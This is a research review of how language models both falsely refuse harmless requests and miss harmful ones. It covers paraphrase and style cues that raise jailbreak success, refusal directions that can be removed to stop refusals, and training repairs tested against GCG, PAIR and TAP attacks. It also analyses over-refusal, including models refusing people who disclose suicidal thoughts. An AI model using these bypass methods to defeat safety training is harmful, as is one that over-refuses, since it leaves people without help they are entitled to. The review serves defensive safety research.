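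Guard models give better evidence about cues, because they produce a score that indicates how close a text is to their decision boundary. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased texts for six guards and counted how often the label flipped. Depending on the guard, 24% to 83% of texts with mid-range scores flipped, as we would expect near a boundary. But 36% to 75% of the texts that the guards had confidently labelled unsafe also flipped, compared with under 1% of those they had confidently labelled safe.

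Nearness to the boundary doesn't easily explain the flips among texts confidently rated unsafe. Reliance on alarming words would explain them more easily, since a paraphrase can easily drop such a word but will rarely introduce one. Regression to the mean could also explain them. If most of the texts were harmless, a high danger score would often be a fluke, and a paraphrase would tend to score lower. The flip rates don't distinguish corrected false alarms from newly missed harm.

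A model can also rely on a cue and still respond consistently to paraphrases. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models refused more requests when a prefix claimed legal authority, for example by presenting the user as a lawyer. Rewording the lawyer prefix barely affected Llama, which refused 11 of 200 requests with one version and 12 with the other. Apertus, another small model, went from 34 refusals to 57. Llama would pass a paraphrase test, even though the claim of authority raised its refusals in both versions. Consistency under rewording therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the cue may be an idea that both wordings express.

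If rewording a request changes what the user is asking for, a different response isn't a sign of brittleness. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports that refusals across eight models rose from 52% to 88% when a request for help with misconduct became a question about whether the act was acceptable. Helping with an act and judging it are different tasks, which is a reason for models to treat the two versions differently.

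### Irrelevant style in harmful requests

The same problem affects the largest study of style and safety. Xiao and colleagues took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets and removed the words that only specified a form of response, such as "create a list of". The attack success rate was higher with the original wording in 32 of the 36 models they tested.

Removing those words sometimes also removed part of the request. "Write a script that can exploit vulnerabilities" became "Exploit vulnerabilities", which a chatbot can't do by writing text. Some of the difference may therefore come from the shortened requests giving the chatbot less chance to produce a harmful answer.

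Adding a style avoids this problem. Xiao and colleagues took 50 harmful intents and asked for the response in six different styles. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate rose by:

- 28.7 percentage points for Shakespearean English
- 13.4 for a news story
- 10.2 for a poem
- 5.1 for a legal document
- 3.5 for a code function
- 1.5 for a list

The effect varies greatly and is smallest for the list format, the paper's main example. Asking for a legal document raised the rate in 16 of the 36 models, while asking for Shakespearean English raised it in 31.

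Xiao and colleagues tried to explain the effect using the models' attention weights, which determine how much each part of a text influences the processing of the others. Models that gave more weight to the style words than to the harmful content tended to show a larger effect, with a rank correlation of 0.456. The correlation did not hold on two of the seven test sets, and researchers disagree about how much attention weights explain. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, the style phrases that raised attack success were more common in the data used to teach the models to follow instructions. Neither newer nor larger models were reliably less affected.

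Their training experiment gives stronger evidence that models learn to treat style as a cue to comply. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that either all asked for lists or all asked for poems. Attack success rose most for harmful requests in the style used in training. It also rose for harmful requests that asked for a list in different words, but much less for those that shared only the opening word "create" with the training instructions. The model had apparently learned to associate the idea of a list with requests it should fulfil.

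In a larger training run with 10,000 poem-style instructions, the attack success rate for harmful requests written as poems rose by 39 percentage points. Adding refusal examples in mixed styles reduced the rise to 17 points, and adding 50 refusal examples in poem style removed it. This supports shared shortcuts as an explanation for missed harm, because the cue came from the training data and matching counterexamples weakened its effect. But Xiao and colleagues measured usefulness on ordinary instructions, so the experiment does not show whether the same cue affects false refusals.

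### Required formats and false refusals

Requiring a particular output format can also make models refuse many more harmless requests. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages. When the models had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and give their decision as REFUSE, COMPLY or ABSTAIN, they refused 45% to 55% of harmless tasks on average, depending on the language. In free text, the median was about 2%. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o refused 65% of the harmless tasks in JSON and none in free text, while Grok 4 refused under 4% even in JSON.

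This changes more than the format, because the instructions name refusal as one of three options. A model asked to choose a label may pick REFUSE for a task it would have carried out in free text. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) describes the reverse effect. Several older models refused more often to say whether a text was offensive when prompts demanded an answer less strictly, with Llama 3 8B refusing 55% of the time. Together, the two results suggest that models react to whether the instructions leave room for refusal, rather than to strict formatting itself.

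IndicJR doesn't establish whether models that are sensitive to format are also easier to attack. Its main jailbreak measure surrounds harmless tasks with attack-style language and counts a jailbreak as successful when the model carries out the task, which is often what a user would want. Llama 3.3 70B refused 92% of plain harmless tasks in the structured format but complied with 98% of the tasks in attack-style language. If it refused tasks because they looked dangerous, we would expect it to refuse more of those in attack-style language than the plain ones.

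### What an average says about the worst case

How well repeated tries work for an attacker depends on how a model's failures are distributed across requests, as well as on its average failure rate. Suppose two models each answer 1% of harmful requests on average. Given 100 such requests, the first model always answers the same one and always refuses the other 99, while the second has a 1% chance of answering any of them on each try. After trying every request 100 times, an attacker would have answers to one request from the first model and to about 63 from the second.

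Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 experiment, GPT-4o answered 57 of 100 harmful requests after a single rewording into the past tense. If every request had had a 57% chance of being answered on each try, 20 tries would almost certainly have gotten answers to all 100, but 12 were never answered. These success rates don't apply to current models.

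If ordinary rewordings of a harmful request sometimes get an answer, those rewordings are working attacks. An attacker who can produce similar ones will need about 1/p tries to find one that works, where p is the average success rate per try. In that case, brittleness and adversarial vulnerability are the same failure, and the attacker only has to be persistent to exploit it. The average success rate is then a minimum estimate of the danger.

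The success rate measured on random rewordings can't serve as a maximum for deliberate attacks. If none of 300 random rewordings gets a harmful answer, the true success rate could still be 1%, because at that rate 300 tries would all fail about 5% of the time. At a 1% success rate, an attacker making another 300 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A designed attack may also use a style or format that no ordinary paraphrase contains, as the requests for Shakespearean English did. Even a very large sample of ordinary rewordings would miss such an attack.

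## Measurements inside models: recognising harm and deciding to refuse

When a model answers a harmful request, the response doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. A false refusal is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers with access to a model's weights can try to distinguish these cases by examining its internal computations.

### Activations, probes and directions

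A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands long, called activations. The activations at the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request, so researchers often measure the activations there, for example by training a probe (a simple classifier) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

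The difference-of-means method needs even less training. It averages the activations for a set of harmful requests and for a set of harmless ones, then subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose each request produced only two numbers, with harmful requests averaging (5, 4) and harmless ones (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). A request's score along r is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second.

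| | Activations | Score along r | Activations after removing r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful request | (5, 4) | 6.2 | (1.28, −0.96) |
| Average harmless request | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (1.28, −0.96) |

A probe could call a request harmful if it scores above 3.7, halfway between the two averages. A researcher can also intervene. Adding (3, 4) to the average harmless request turns it into the average harmful one. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it:

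x′ = x − (r · x) r

The two averages are then equal. If the model now answers requests it used to refuse, the direction helped cause the refusals. A successful probe can't establish this, because it only shows that the information is present.

### One direction, then a cone

The best-known use of this method is in the 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, researchers calculated directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and kept the one that worked best on a separate set. Removing this direction from every layer largely stopped the models from refusing 100 new harmful instructions, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

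The same direction seemed to be involved in attacks. In a small Qwen model, a suffix designed to defeat refusal reduced the activations' alignment with the direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The researchers tried only one designed suffix on one model.

These results seemed to support a single mechanism, since pushing one way along the direction produced false refusals and pushing the other way produced missed harm. They also fit the one-threshold account, because adding a fixed amount to every request's score has the same effect as lowering the refusal threshold. But the researchers induced these errors themselves, and a model's ordinary errors may arise differently. They also built the direction from requests that differed both in how harmful they were and in how the models responded, so, as they acknowledge, it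 could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Removing the direction also didn't always make a model answer harmful requests. In another test, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests without its usual system prompt, but to only 23% with it.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a direction step by step until adding it caused refusals and removing it suppressed them, while changing answers to harmless requests as little as possible. Removing a direction found by averaging lowers a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Removing the optimised directions instead reduced that loss by 40% on average, so some effects of the direction found by averaging were unnecessary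 for controlling refusal.

They then found sets of perpendicular directions in which every mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal, and called such a set a concept cone. But a model with a single decision rule can also have a concept cone. Suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activations add up to more than 10, and a harmful request produces (6, 6). Setting either number to zero leaves a total of 6, so the model answers. Raising either number enough makes it refuse. Both axes and every direction between them therefore control refusal, even though the model has only one rule.

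Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed, taking later layers into account. They found several and concluded that distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But in the two-number example, removing one number also leaves the other unchanged, even though the same rule uses both. Given the cone results, false refusals and missed harm could depend on different directions, but the results don't show that they do.

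### Using the models' mistakes to separate harm from refusal

When a model responds correctly, it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so correct responses can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* therefore examines mistakes, where the model refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, the researchers calculated the average activations for correctly refused and correctly answered requests, then checked which average the mistaken cases resembled more. Activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model refused at the end of the template markers that follow.

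Leaving out those markers also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen 2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. This is brittleness, because the requests hadn't changed, although people using an ordinary chat service would not encounter a missing marker.

The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusal rates of up to 94% and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. To test whether the two directions have the same effect, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

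For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical refusal word. Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, weakening the harmfulness direction produced "No", but weakening the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction mostly affects whether it uses refusal language.

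The researchers also built a detector from the harmfulness signal and ran it on requests the models had handled wrongly. The table shows the share the detector classified correctly. The last three columns cover successful jailbreaks.

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Answered harmful requests | Designed suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
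| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the false refusals came with an internal signal that the request was harmless. But in Llama 3 and Qwen 2, the detector missed over 40% of the plain harmful requests that the models had answered, so the models may also have failed to recognise the harm. Adversarial suffixes nearly always left the harm signal in place, while persuasion, which presents a harmful request with arguments for answering it, often changed the signal.

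The false-refusal column may be too favourable. The refused requests came from XSTest, and some of the harmless examples the researchers used to build the detector were XSTest questions that the models had answered. The detector could partly be responding to the style of that test. The researchers also report that it can fail on requests unlike those used to build it.

### A faulty link between recognition and refusal

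If a model can represent a request correctly and still respond wrongly, both false refusals and missed harm can come from a faulty link between recognition and refusal. Suppose a model recognises harm perfectly and scores it 1 or 0. It also scores alarming wording 1 or 0, and refuses when

0.4 × harm + 0.6 × wording > 0.5

A harmless request with alarming words scores 0.6, so the model refuses it. A harmful request in plain words scores 0.4, so the model answers. Exchanging the two weights corrects both errors without any improvement in recognition. No change of threshold could do this, because the harmless request scores higher than the harmful one. An outsider who calculated d′ from this model's refusals would conclude that it was bad at recognising harm. (Kwon's finding that refusal depends mainly on harm suggests that the real weight on wording is usually smaller than in this example.)

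Here the faulty link between recognising harm and refusing is also a shortcut, since a surface cue has too much influence on the decision. The two explanations differ when alarming words make a model represent a harmless request as harmful, because a stronger link would only carry that mistake into the decision. They also differ when the link fails without any misleading words. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model that detected harm in much the same way across languages but refused unevenly. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and it was far larger in the late layers, growing from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

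The order of training may explain why the link is weaker than recognition. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares published versions of OLMo 3 7B from different stages of training, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The model's representation of moral content formed while it was learning from general text, and after chat training it still had a cosine of 0.76 with its earlier version. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent before chat training, about twice what chance would give. So the model learned about right and wrong from a vast range of text but learned when to refuse largely from a later and presumably much narrower set of examples.

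Reblitz-Richardson also exchanged parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. The more moral content he exchanged, the more the model's moral judgements changed. Refusal responded to a single harm direction and hardly at all to the rest of the moral content, and about three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral content. This causal result comes from one model. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal seemed to draw on moral content more broadly, and the results for Qwen 2.5 7B were inconclusive.

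The strength of the link also seems to vary with the model or with how researchers measure it. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse most harmless requests, but *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even greatly strengthening its own recognition direction did not increase refusals. According to *HARC* (2026), the two directions are closely coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

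### Do false refusals have a geometry of their own?

According to the faulty-link explanation, a false refusal uses the same final step as a correct one. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that the two kinds of refusal differ inside the model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks to perform on alarming text, such as translating a violent question or judging its sentiment, and counted refusals of these tasks as false. They calculated refusal directions for each task and measured how much of the whole set a single direction could capture. They repeated the analysis on two other models.

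| Model | Correct refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Llama, correct refusals pointed in much the same direction across tasks, while false refusals varied from task to task and needed more dimensions to describe. This difference was small in the other two models. The cosine similarity between the directions for false and correct refusals was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, where the two were close to identical. Maskey and colleagues describe the false-refusal result as weaker outside Llama. Most tasks produced fewer than 20 false refusals, so the estimated directions will vary somewhat by chance.

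A probe could distinguish false refusals from correct ones almost perfectly as early as the first layer. But the harmful instructions and the harmless tasks were worded differently and came from different datasets, and Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have picked up those differences. Its accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model treats the two kinds of refusal differently from the start.

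Wording may also explain why Maskey and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the earlier study of harmfulness and refusal. That study found that false refusals grouped with correct refusals at the end of the prompt, whereas Maskey and colleagues found them close to answered requests for the same task. Two translation prompts share most of their instructions, so their activations may be similar whether or not the model goes on to refuse.

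Maskey and colleagues' removal test is more informative about causes. Removing the general refusal direction reduced correct refusals from 65% to 20% and false refusals from 55% to 25%. A method that used separate directions for each task eliminated the false refusals, but correct refusals still fell to 30%. Both methods reduced both kinds of refusal, so the two kinds apparently share part of their mechanism in this model, although the researchers emphasise that the second method was more precise. They ran the experiment once, with only 48 false refusals, all from two of the tasks.

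To find individual components that cause false refusals, they also copied the output of one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) from an answered prompt into a refused one. The most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 false refusals, so any faulty part isn't a single head that a developer could replace.

### Suppressing refusal when someone discloses suicidal thoughts

People who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are usually asking for support, and a refusal can leave them without it. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied how eight models replied to such disclosures in about 3,200 social-media posts. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini refused or failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 10% to 19%. Most of the other models rarely did.

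Goel and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. The direction still predicted which disclosures these two models would refuse. They then removed the direction and had another model check the replies for 29 problems, including inattention to what the person had written, stigma and inaccurate information. The table gives results for a sample of Reddit posts chosen to contain many refusals. Each cell shows the share of replies that refused or didn't engage, then the share with at least one problem.

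| Condition | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 35.3% / 44.7% | 34.0% / 48.2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 18.6% / 71.4% | 0.3% / 71.9% |
| Random direction removed | 31.4% / 47.8% | 30.9% / 46.4% |
| Post labels and clinicians' guidance in the prompt | 1.7% / 2.9% | 0.5% / 2.8% |

Removing the direction made the models engage more, but in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, a larger share of their replies had problems. In the sixth, the share stayed the same. The models also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide or self-harm. Guidance written with clinicians reduced both refusals and problems.

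These false refusals depended heavily on the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Maskey and colleagues found the clearest separation, removing that direction eliminated nearly all of the false refusals. False refusals may therefore depend on the shared direction more for some kinds of request than for others. But correctly linking recognition to refusal would not have been enough to produce a good reply. When Goel and colleagues told Llama which signs of suicidal thinking a Reddit post contained, its refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of replies with problems rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

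The guidance did more than suppress refusal. When the researchers reversed the shift it caused along Phi-4-mini's refusal direction, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had problems. An automatic judge assessed the replies, so the results don't show how a person in distress would have experienced them.

### From geometry to cause

The faulty-link explanation assumes that the harmfulness signal represents harm and that the model normally uses it, but neither assumption is certain. The probes in *The Illusion of Intent* ranked most malicious prompts as safer than benign ones once the alarming words were removed, so a signal that researchers label "harmfulness" may partly depend on vocabulary. The refused XSTest questions are some evidence against this, because the detector classified most of them as harmless even though they contain alarming words.

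A genuine signal of harm may also have little influence on the response. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 scored the harmful prompt higher in about 95% of harmful–harmless pairs, but changing one decision about which computations the model ran could still reverse whether it refused.

Interventions are better evidence of use, but a large change to the activations may put the model in a state that no real request produces. A refusal may then disappear because the change disrupted the model in general. Testing random changes of the same size helps to detect this. Goel and colleagues shifted Llama's activations along the refusal direction to imitate the effect of the clinicians' guidance. Refusals fell, but random shifts reduced them by a comparable amount. In Phi-4-mini, random shifts did not have that effect.

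Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than they might seem. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the token just before the reply vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, while those within the request vary in many more. He argues that the architecture therefore tends to make the directions for what a request contains nearly perpendicular to those for what the model decides. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, but the researchers measured the two directions at different tokens. Their test with "Certainly" and "No" is better evidence because it shows that the two directions affect the same answer differently.

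Most of these experiments used open models with between 4 and 20 billion parameters. Larger models may connect recognition and refusal differently, particularly if they reason in writing before they reply. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the written reasoning of GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, could switch the model from complying to refusing, or the reverse. In such a model, the connection between recognition and refusal depends partly on reasoning that the model has not yet written when researchers take their measurements at the end of the prompt.

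## Repair experiments: whether reducing one failure reduces the other

In a repair experiment, researchers change a model's training to reduce one failure, then measure the effect on the others. This is the strongest available test of a common cause because the starting model and test questions stay the same and only the training differs. If false refusals and missed harm come from shared shortcuts, a repair that reduces false refusals should also make the model answer fewer harmful requests. If one threshold controls both, the model should answer more of them, and if the causes are separate, the number should stay roughly the same.

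However, many published repairs combine several changes. If both failures become less common, one change may have reduced the first and another the second, so the result doesn't show that the failures have the same cause. The most useful experiments also test each change alone.

### A repair for words and a repair for templates

Liu and colleagues found training curves suggesting that models come to rely first on the chat template and then on alarming words. The team built a separate repair for each shortcut and called the combination DeShortcut-Align.

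The word repair starts by finding the words on which refusals depend. The researchers take a harmful request that the model refuses, replace one token with a neutral mask, and measure how much the probability of the same refusal changes:

score = | average log-probability of the refusal with the token masked − average log-probability with the token present |

The method averages the log-probability over the tokens of the refusal and over three versions of the prompt, one without a template and two with different amounts of it. Suppose the average is −0.2 for the original request, −1.1 with "exploit" masked and −0.25 with "please" masked. Each word's score is the drop from the original, so "exploit" scores 0.9 and "please" scores 0.05.

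The researchers take up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens, but never more than half of the request, and ask GPT-4o to write a harmless request containing them. A harmful request about breaking into a database might become a question about protecting one. The model is then trained to answer these harmless counterparts helpfully and to refuse the harmful originals. A high score doesn't show whether a word is a misleading cue or really conveys the harm, since masking either would affect the refusal. But once the same words appear in requests that call for opposite responses, they alone no longer predict when to refuse.

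The template repair runs each request through the model twice, once normally and once with the model's attention to the template blocked, and trains it to give the same safe response both times. During reinforcement learning, the repair uses only responses that a judge scored above 0.8, so that the model does not learn to repeat its own unsafe answers.

### What each repair changed

Liu and colleagues tested the repairs separately and together on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They took harmful requests from three public sets and used Llama Guard to judge the responses. To measure false refusals, they sampled 100 harmless requests from each of three sets, including XSTest. They counted any response that fell short of a full answer or added a needless warning as a false refusal, so their rates are higher than if they had counted only outright refusals. The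 table gives the results for reinforcement learning. The template gap is the difference between the table's first two columns of results.

| Training | Harm handled safely, with template | Harm handled safely, without template | Template gap (points) | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 93.4% | 6.54 | 74.33% |
| Word repair only | 98.4% | 85.5% | 12.94 | 28.67% |
| Template repair only | 99.3% | 96.6% | 2.64 | 70.00% |
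| Both repairs | 97.1% | 93.4% | 3.63 | 31.00% |

The word repair cut false refusals by 46 percentage points but nearly doubled the template gap, a measure of brittleness. The template repair more than halved that gap but cut false refusals by only four percentage points.

The doubling could mean that a model that loses one shortcut relies more on the other, and Liu and colleagues describe such a shift early in training. It could also be a side effect of a looser threshold, which leaves harmful requests with less margin. Converting the percentages to positions on a bell curve, as in the calculation of d′, allows for a change in threshold. On that scale, the word repair did not make the model more dependent on the template. Removing the template lowers the apparent danger of harmful requests by about 1.6 standard deviations after standard training, 1.1 after the word repair and 0.6 after the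 template repair. In a parallel experiment with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example responses, the figures are 0.54, 0.51 and 0.25.

Each repair therefore mainly fixed its own failure. This is evidence against a single component causing both failures, because fixing only the false refusals would still have left the model brittle. It is consistent with a weaker kind of common cause, in which one defect in training, that easy cues predict the reward, leads the model to learn several shortcuts, and each shortcut needs its own counterexamples to correct it.

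Combining both repairs narrowed the template gap only because performance with the template got worse. Without the template, the model handled 93.4% of harmful requests safely, the same as after standard training. In two other models, the combination improved safety without the template, from 87.9% to 91.3% in a 14-billion-parameter model and from 86.1% to 92.9% in Qwen3 4B. It also roughly halved false refusals in those two models.

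Liu and colleagues report one training run for each row of the table. They repeated only the supervised version, three times, on the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. In those runs, the combination reduced the average template gap from 23.8 to 11.9 points and false refusals from 34.1% to 27.9%, while safety with the template stayed at 85%.

### Better discrimination or a looser threshold

A fall in false refusals from 74% to 31% could mean that the model has become better at recognising harmless requests or only that it refuses less readily. The values below for d′ (how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests) and c (its threshold for refusing, where a lower value means it refuses more readily) are calculated from the percentages for the 7B model with its template. They are approximate, partly because some safe responses to harmful requests are not refusals.

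| Training | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Standard | 2.5 | −1.9 |
| Word repair only | 2.7 | −0.8 |
| Template repair only | 1.9 | −1.5 |
| Both repairs | 2.4 | −0.7 |

On these test sets, standard safety training mainly made the model stricter, and the combined repair mainly reversed part of that change. The differences in d′ are too uncertain to rank the repairs, because after standard training the model mishandled only one harmful request across the three sets, and two more errors would have lowered its d′ from 2.5 to about 2.1. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so a model could separate many of them without judging intent.

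A test with paired requests produced a different result. Liu and colleagues took 150 harmful requests and wrote a harmless counterpart for each, using the same high-scoring words. After standard training, the model handled 98.67% of the harmful requests safely but refused 94.67% of the harmless ones, a d′ of only 0.6. With both repairs, the figures were 98.00% and 32.67%, a d′ of 2.5. The repaired model was clearly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that share their alarming vocabulary. If only the threshold had moved, reducing false refusals that far would have left the model handling about 56% of the harmful requests safely.

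However, the harmless counterparts in this test came from the same procedure as those used in training. They tend to state an educational or defensive purpose, so the model may have learned to treat such a statement as a sign of safety. That would be a new surface cue, which an attacker could exploit by claiming a similar purpose.

False refusals may have fallen simply because the counterparts were harmless, in which case any harmless data might have helped. As Liu and colleagues describe the training data, the counterparts were the only harmless requests in it, so the standard model apparently learned from harmful requests alone. A comparison during supervised fine-tuning tests this explanation by choosing the words for the counterparts at random. Random words reduced false refusals from 48.7% to 35.3%, but the share of harmful requests handled safely also fell, from 90.2% to 80.2%. High-scoring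 words reduced false refusals further, to 28.0%, and the share handled safely fell less, to 85.9%.

The corresponding values of d′ are 1.3 for standard training, 1.2 with random words and 1.7 with high-scoring words. Adding harmless data seems to have loosened the refusal threshold, and using high-scoring words also improved discrimination. The random set will have included some high-scoring words by chance, so the comparison may understate their effect. This is some of the better evidence that shortcuts cause false refusals, although it comes from single runs.

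### Whether the repaired model resists attacks

Liu and colleagues also attacked the 7B models with three automated methods, using 100 harmful requests. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, while PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. The table gives the share of requests for which the attack failed.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Average |
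|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, standard | 92% | 70% | 86% | 82.7% |
| Supervised, both repairs | 95% | 86% | 94% | 91.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard | 84% | 96% | 98% | 92.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, both repairs | 95% | 100% | 98% | 97.7% |

The models with both repairs refused fewer harmless requests and resisted these attacks better, as the shared-shortcuts account predicts. But Liu and colleagues don't report results for these attacks on the models with only one repair, so we can't tell whether the word repair contributed to the resistance. The template repair may have produced much of it. Under reinforcement learning, 15 more attacks failed with both repairs, and 11 of them were GCG attacks. Liu and colleagues had set GCG to force a harmful opening immediately after the template marker for the model's turn, and a model that relies less on the template might well resist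 such an attack better.

The two models with only one repair faced jailbreaks in the standard safety sets, which include prompts that other models had already rewritten to get past refusal. Both responded safely to every WildJailbreak prompt and more than 98% of StrongReject prompts, much like the standard model. These scores are too close to the maximum to show which repair helps.

The combined repair did slightly worse on the same sets, falling from 100% to 97.2% on WildJailbreak and from 100% to 98.6% on StrongReject. On harmful requests from real conversations, failures rose from 1 to 17 out of 370. The model missed more harmful requests in these fixed sets but was better at resisting GCG and PAIR, which adapt their attacks to the model. A looser refusal threshold would explain the losses but not the gains, so the combined repair probably did more than loosen the threshold.

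### Harmless data that resembles the harmful data

Xue and colleagues tried a more general repair, using their sanitised training requests as examples of what the model should answer. These requests keep the harmless content of a harmful request. When trained only on refusals, their Llama 3 model went from refusing 3.63% of the sanitised requests to refusing all of them. It also refused 96% of the loose paraphrases, so it had learned to refuse almost anything similar to the harmful requests.

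They then compared two sets of harmless training data, one of about 22,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca collection and the other of 248 examples matched to the harmful requests. In the table, the harmless requests come from Koala (ordinary conversations), JailbreakBench (harmless requests on sensitive subjects) and the hard subset of OR-Bench. The last column shows how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests from SorryBench.

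| Model and training | Harmless data | Koala refused | JailbreakBench refused | OR-Bench Hard refused | SorryBench not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | – | 5.0% | 10% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3, supervised | General | 57.2% | 96% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3, supervised | Matched | 21.1% | 56% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | General | 6.7% | 67% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
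| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Matched | 4.4% | 18% | 57.1% | 25.3% |
| Llama 2, before this training | – | 7.8% | 56% | 4.9% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2, supervised with prefilling | General | 33.3% | 92% | 99.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama 2, supervised with prefilling | Matched | 12.2% | 39% | 55.3% | 25.1% |

In every pair, matched data produced fewer false refusals than general data, even though the matched set was about 90 times smaller. False refusals fell below their level before this training in only a few cases, such as Koala under reinforcement learning, although Xue and colleagues write that their method achieves this. On OR-Bench Hard, every model trained on matched data refused more than half of the harmless requests. One of them, a Qwen 2.5 model, refused 10.4% before training and 51.6% afterwards.

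With the matched data, models also failed to refuse more harmful requests in every pair. The increase was modest for supervised Llama 3, but under reinforcement learning the share of SorryBench requests that the model failed to refuse tripled. Xue and colleagues call this share the attack success rate, but most of these tests appear to use plain harmful requests. Only in the Llama 2 tests does an attacker supply the opening words of the model's reply. In those tests, the repair reduced false refusals and slightly increased adversarial vulnerability.

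A looser refusal threshold can't explain all of this apparent trade-off. Llama 3 trained with supervision on general data refused 99.9% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench Hard and 98.6% of the harmful ones in SorryBench, so by this comparison it could not tell them apart. When trained on matched data, it refused 59.2% of the harmless requests and 92.0% of the harmful ones. Moving the threshold can't produce that separation if apparent danger varies as much among harmless requests as among harmful ones.

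On Koala, supervised Llama 3 became slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Under reinforcement learning there was no such gain, and the matched data mainly made the model less strict. The benefit was largest for harmless requests that look dangerous, as we would expect under the shared-shortcuts account.

The results also depend on how closely the harmless data matches the harmful data. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched requests with looser paraphrases, false refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% and then 60%, while the share of SorryBench requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 8.0% to about 4%. The looser data made the model stricter but also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, with d′ falling from 2.2 to 1.7 and then 1.5. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses refusals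 worded differently and counts some useless replies as successful attacks.

### Adversarial training and its false refusals

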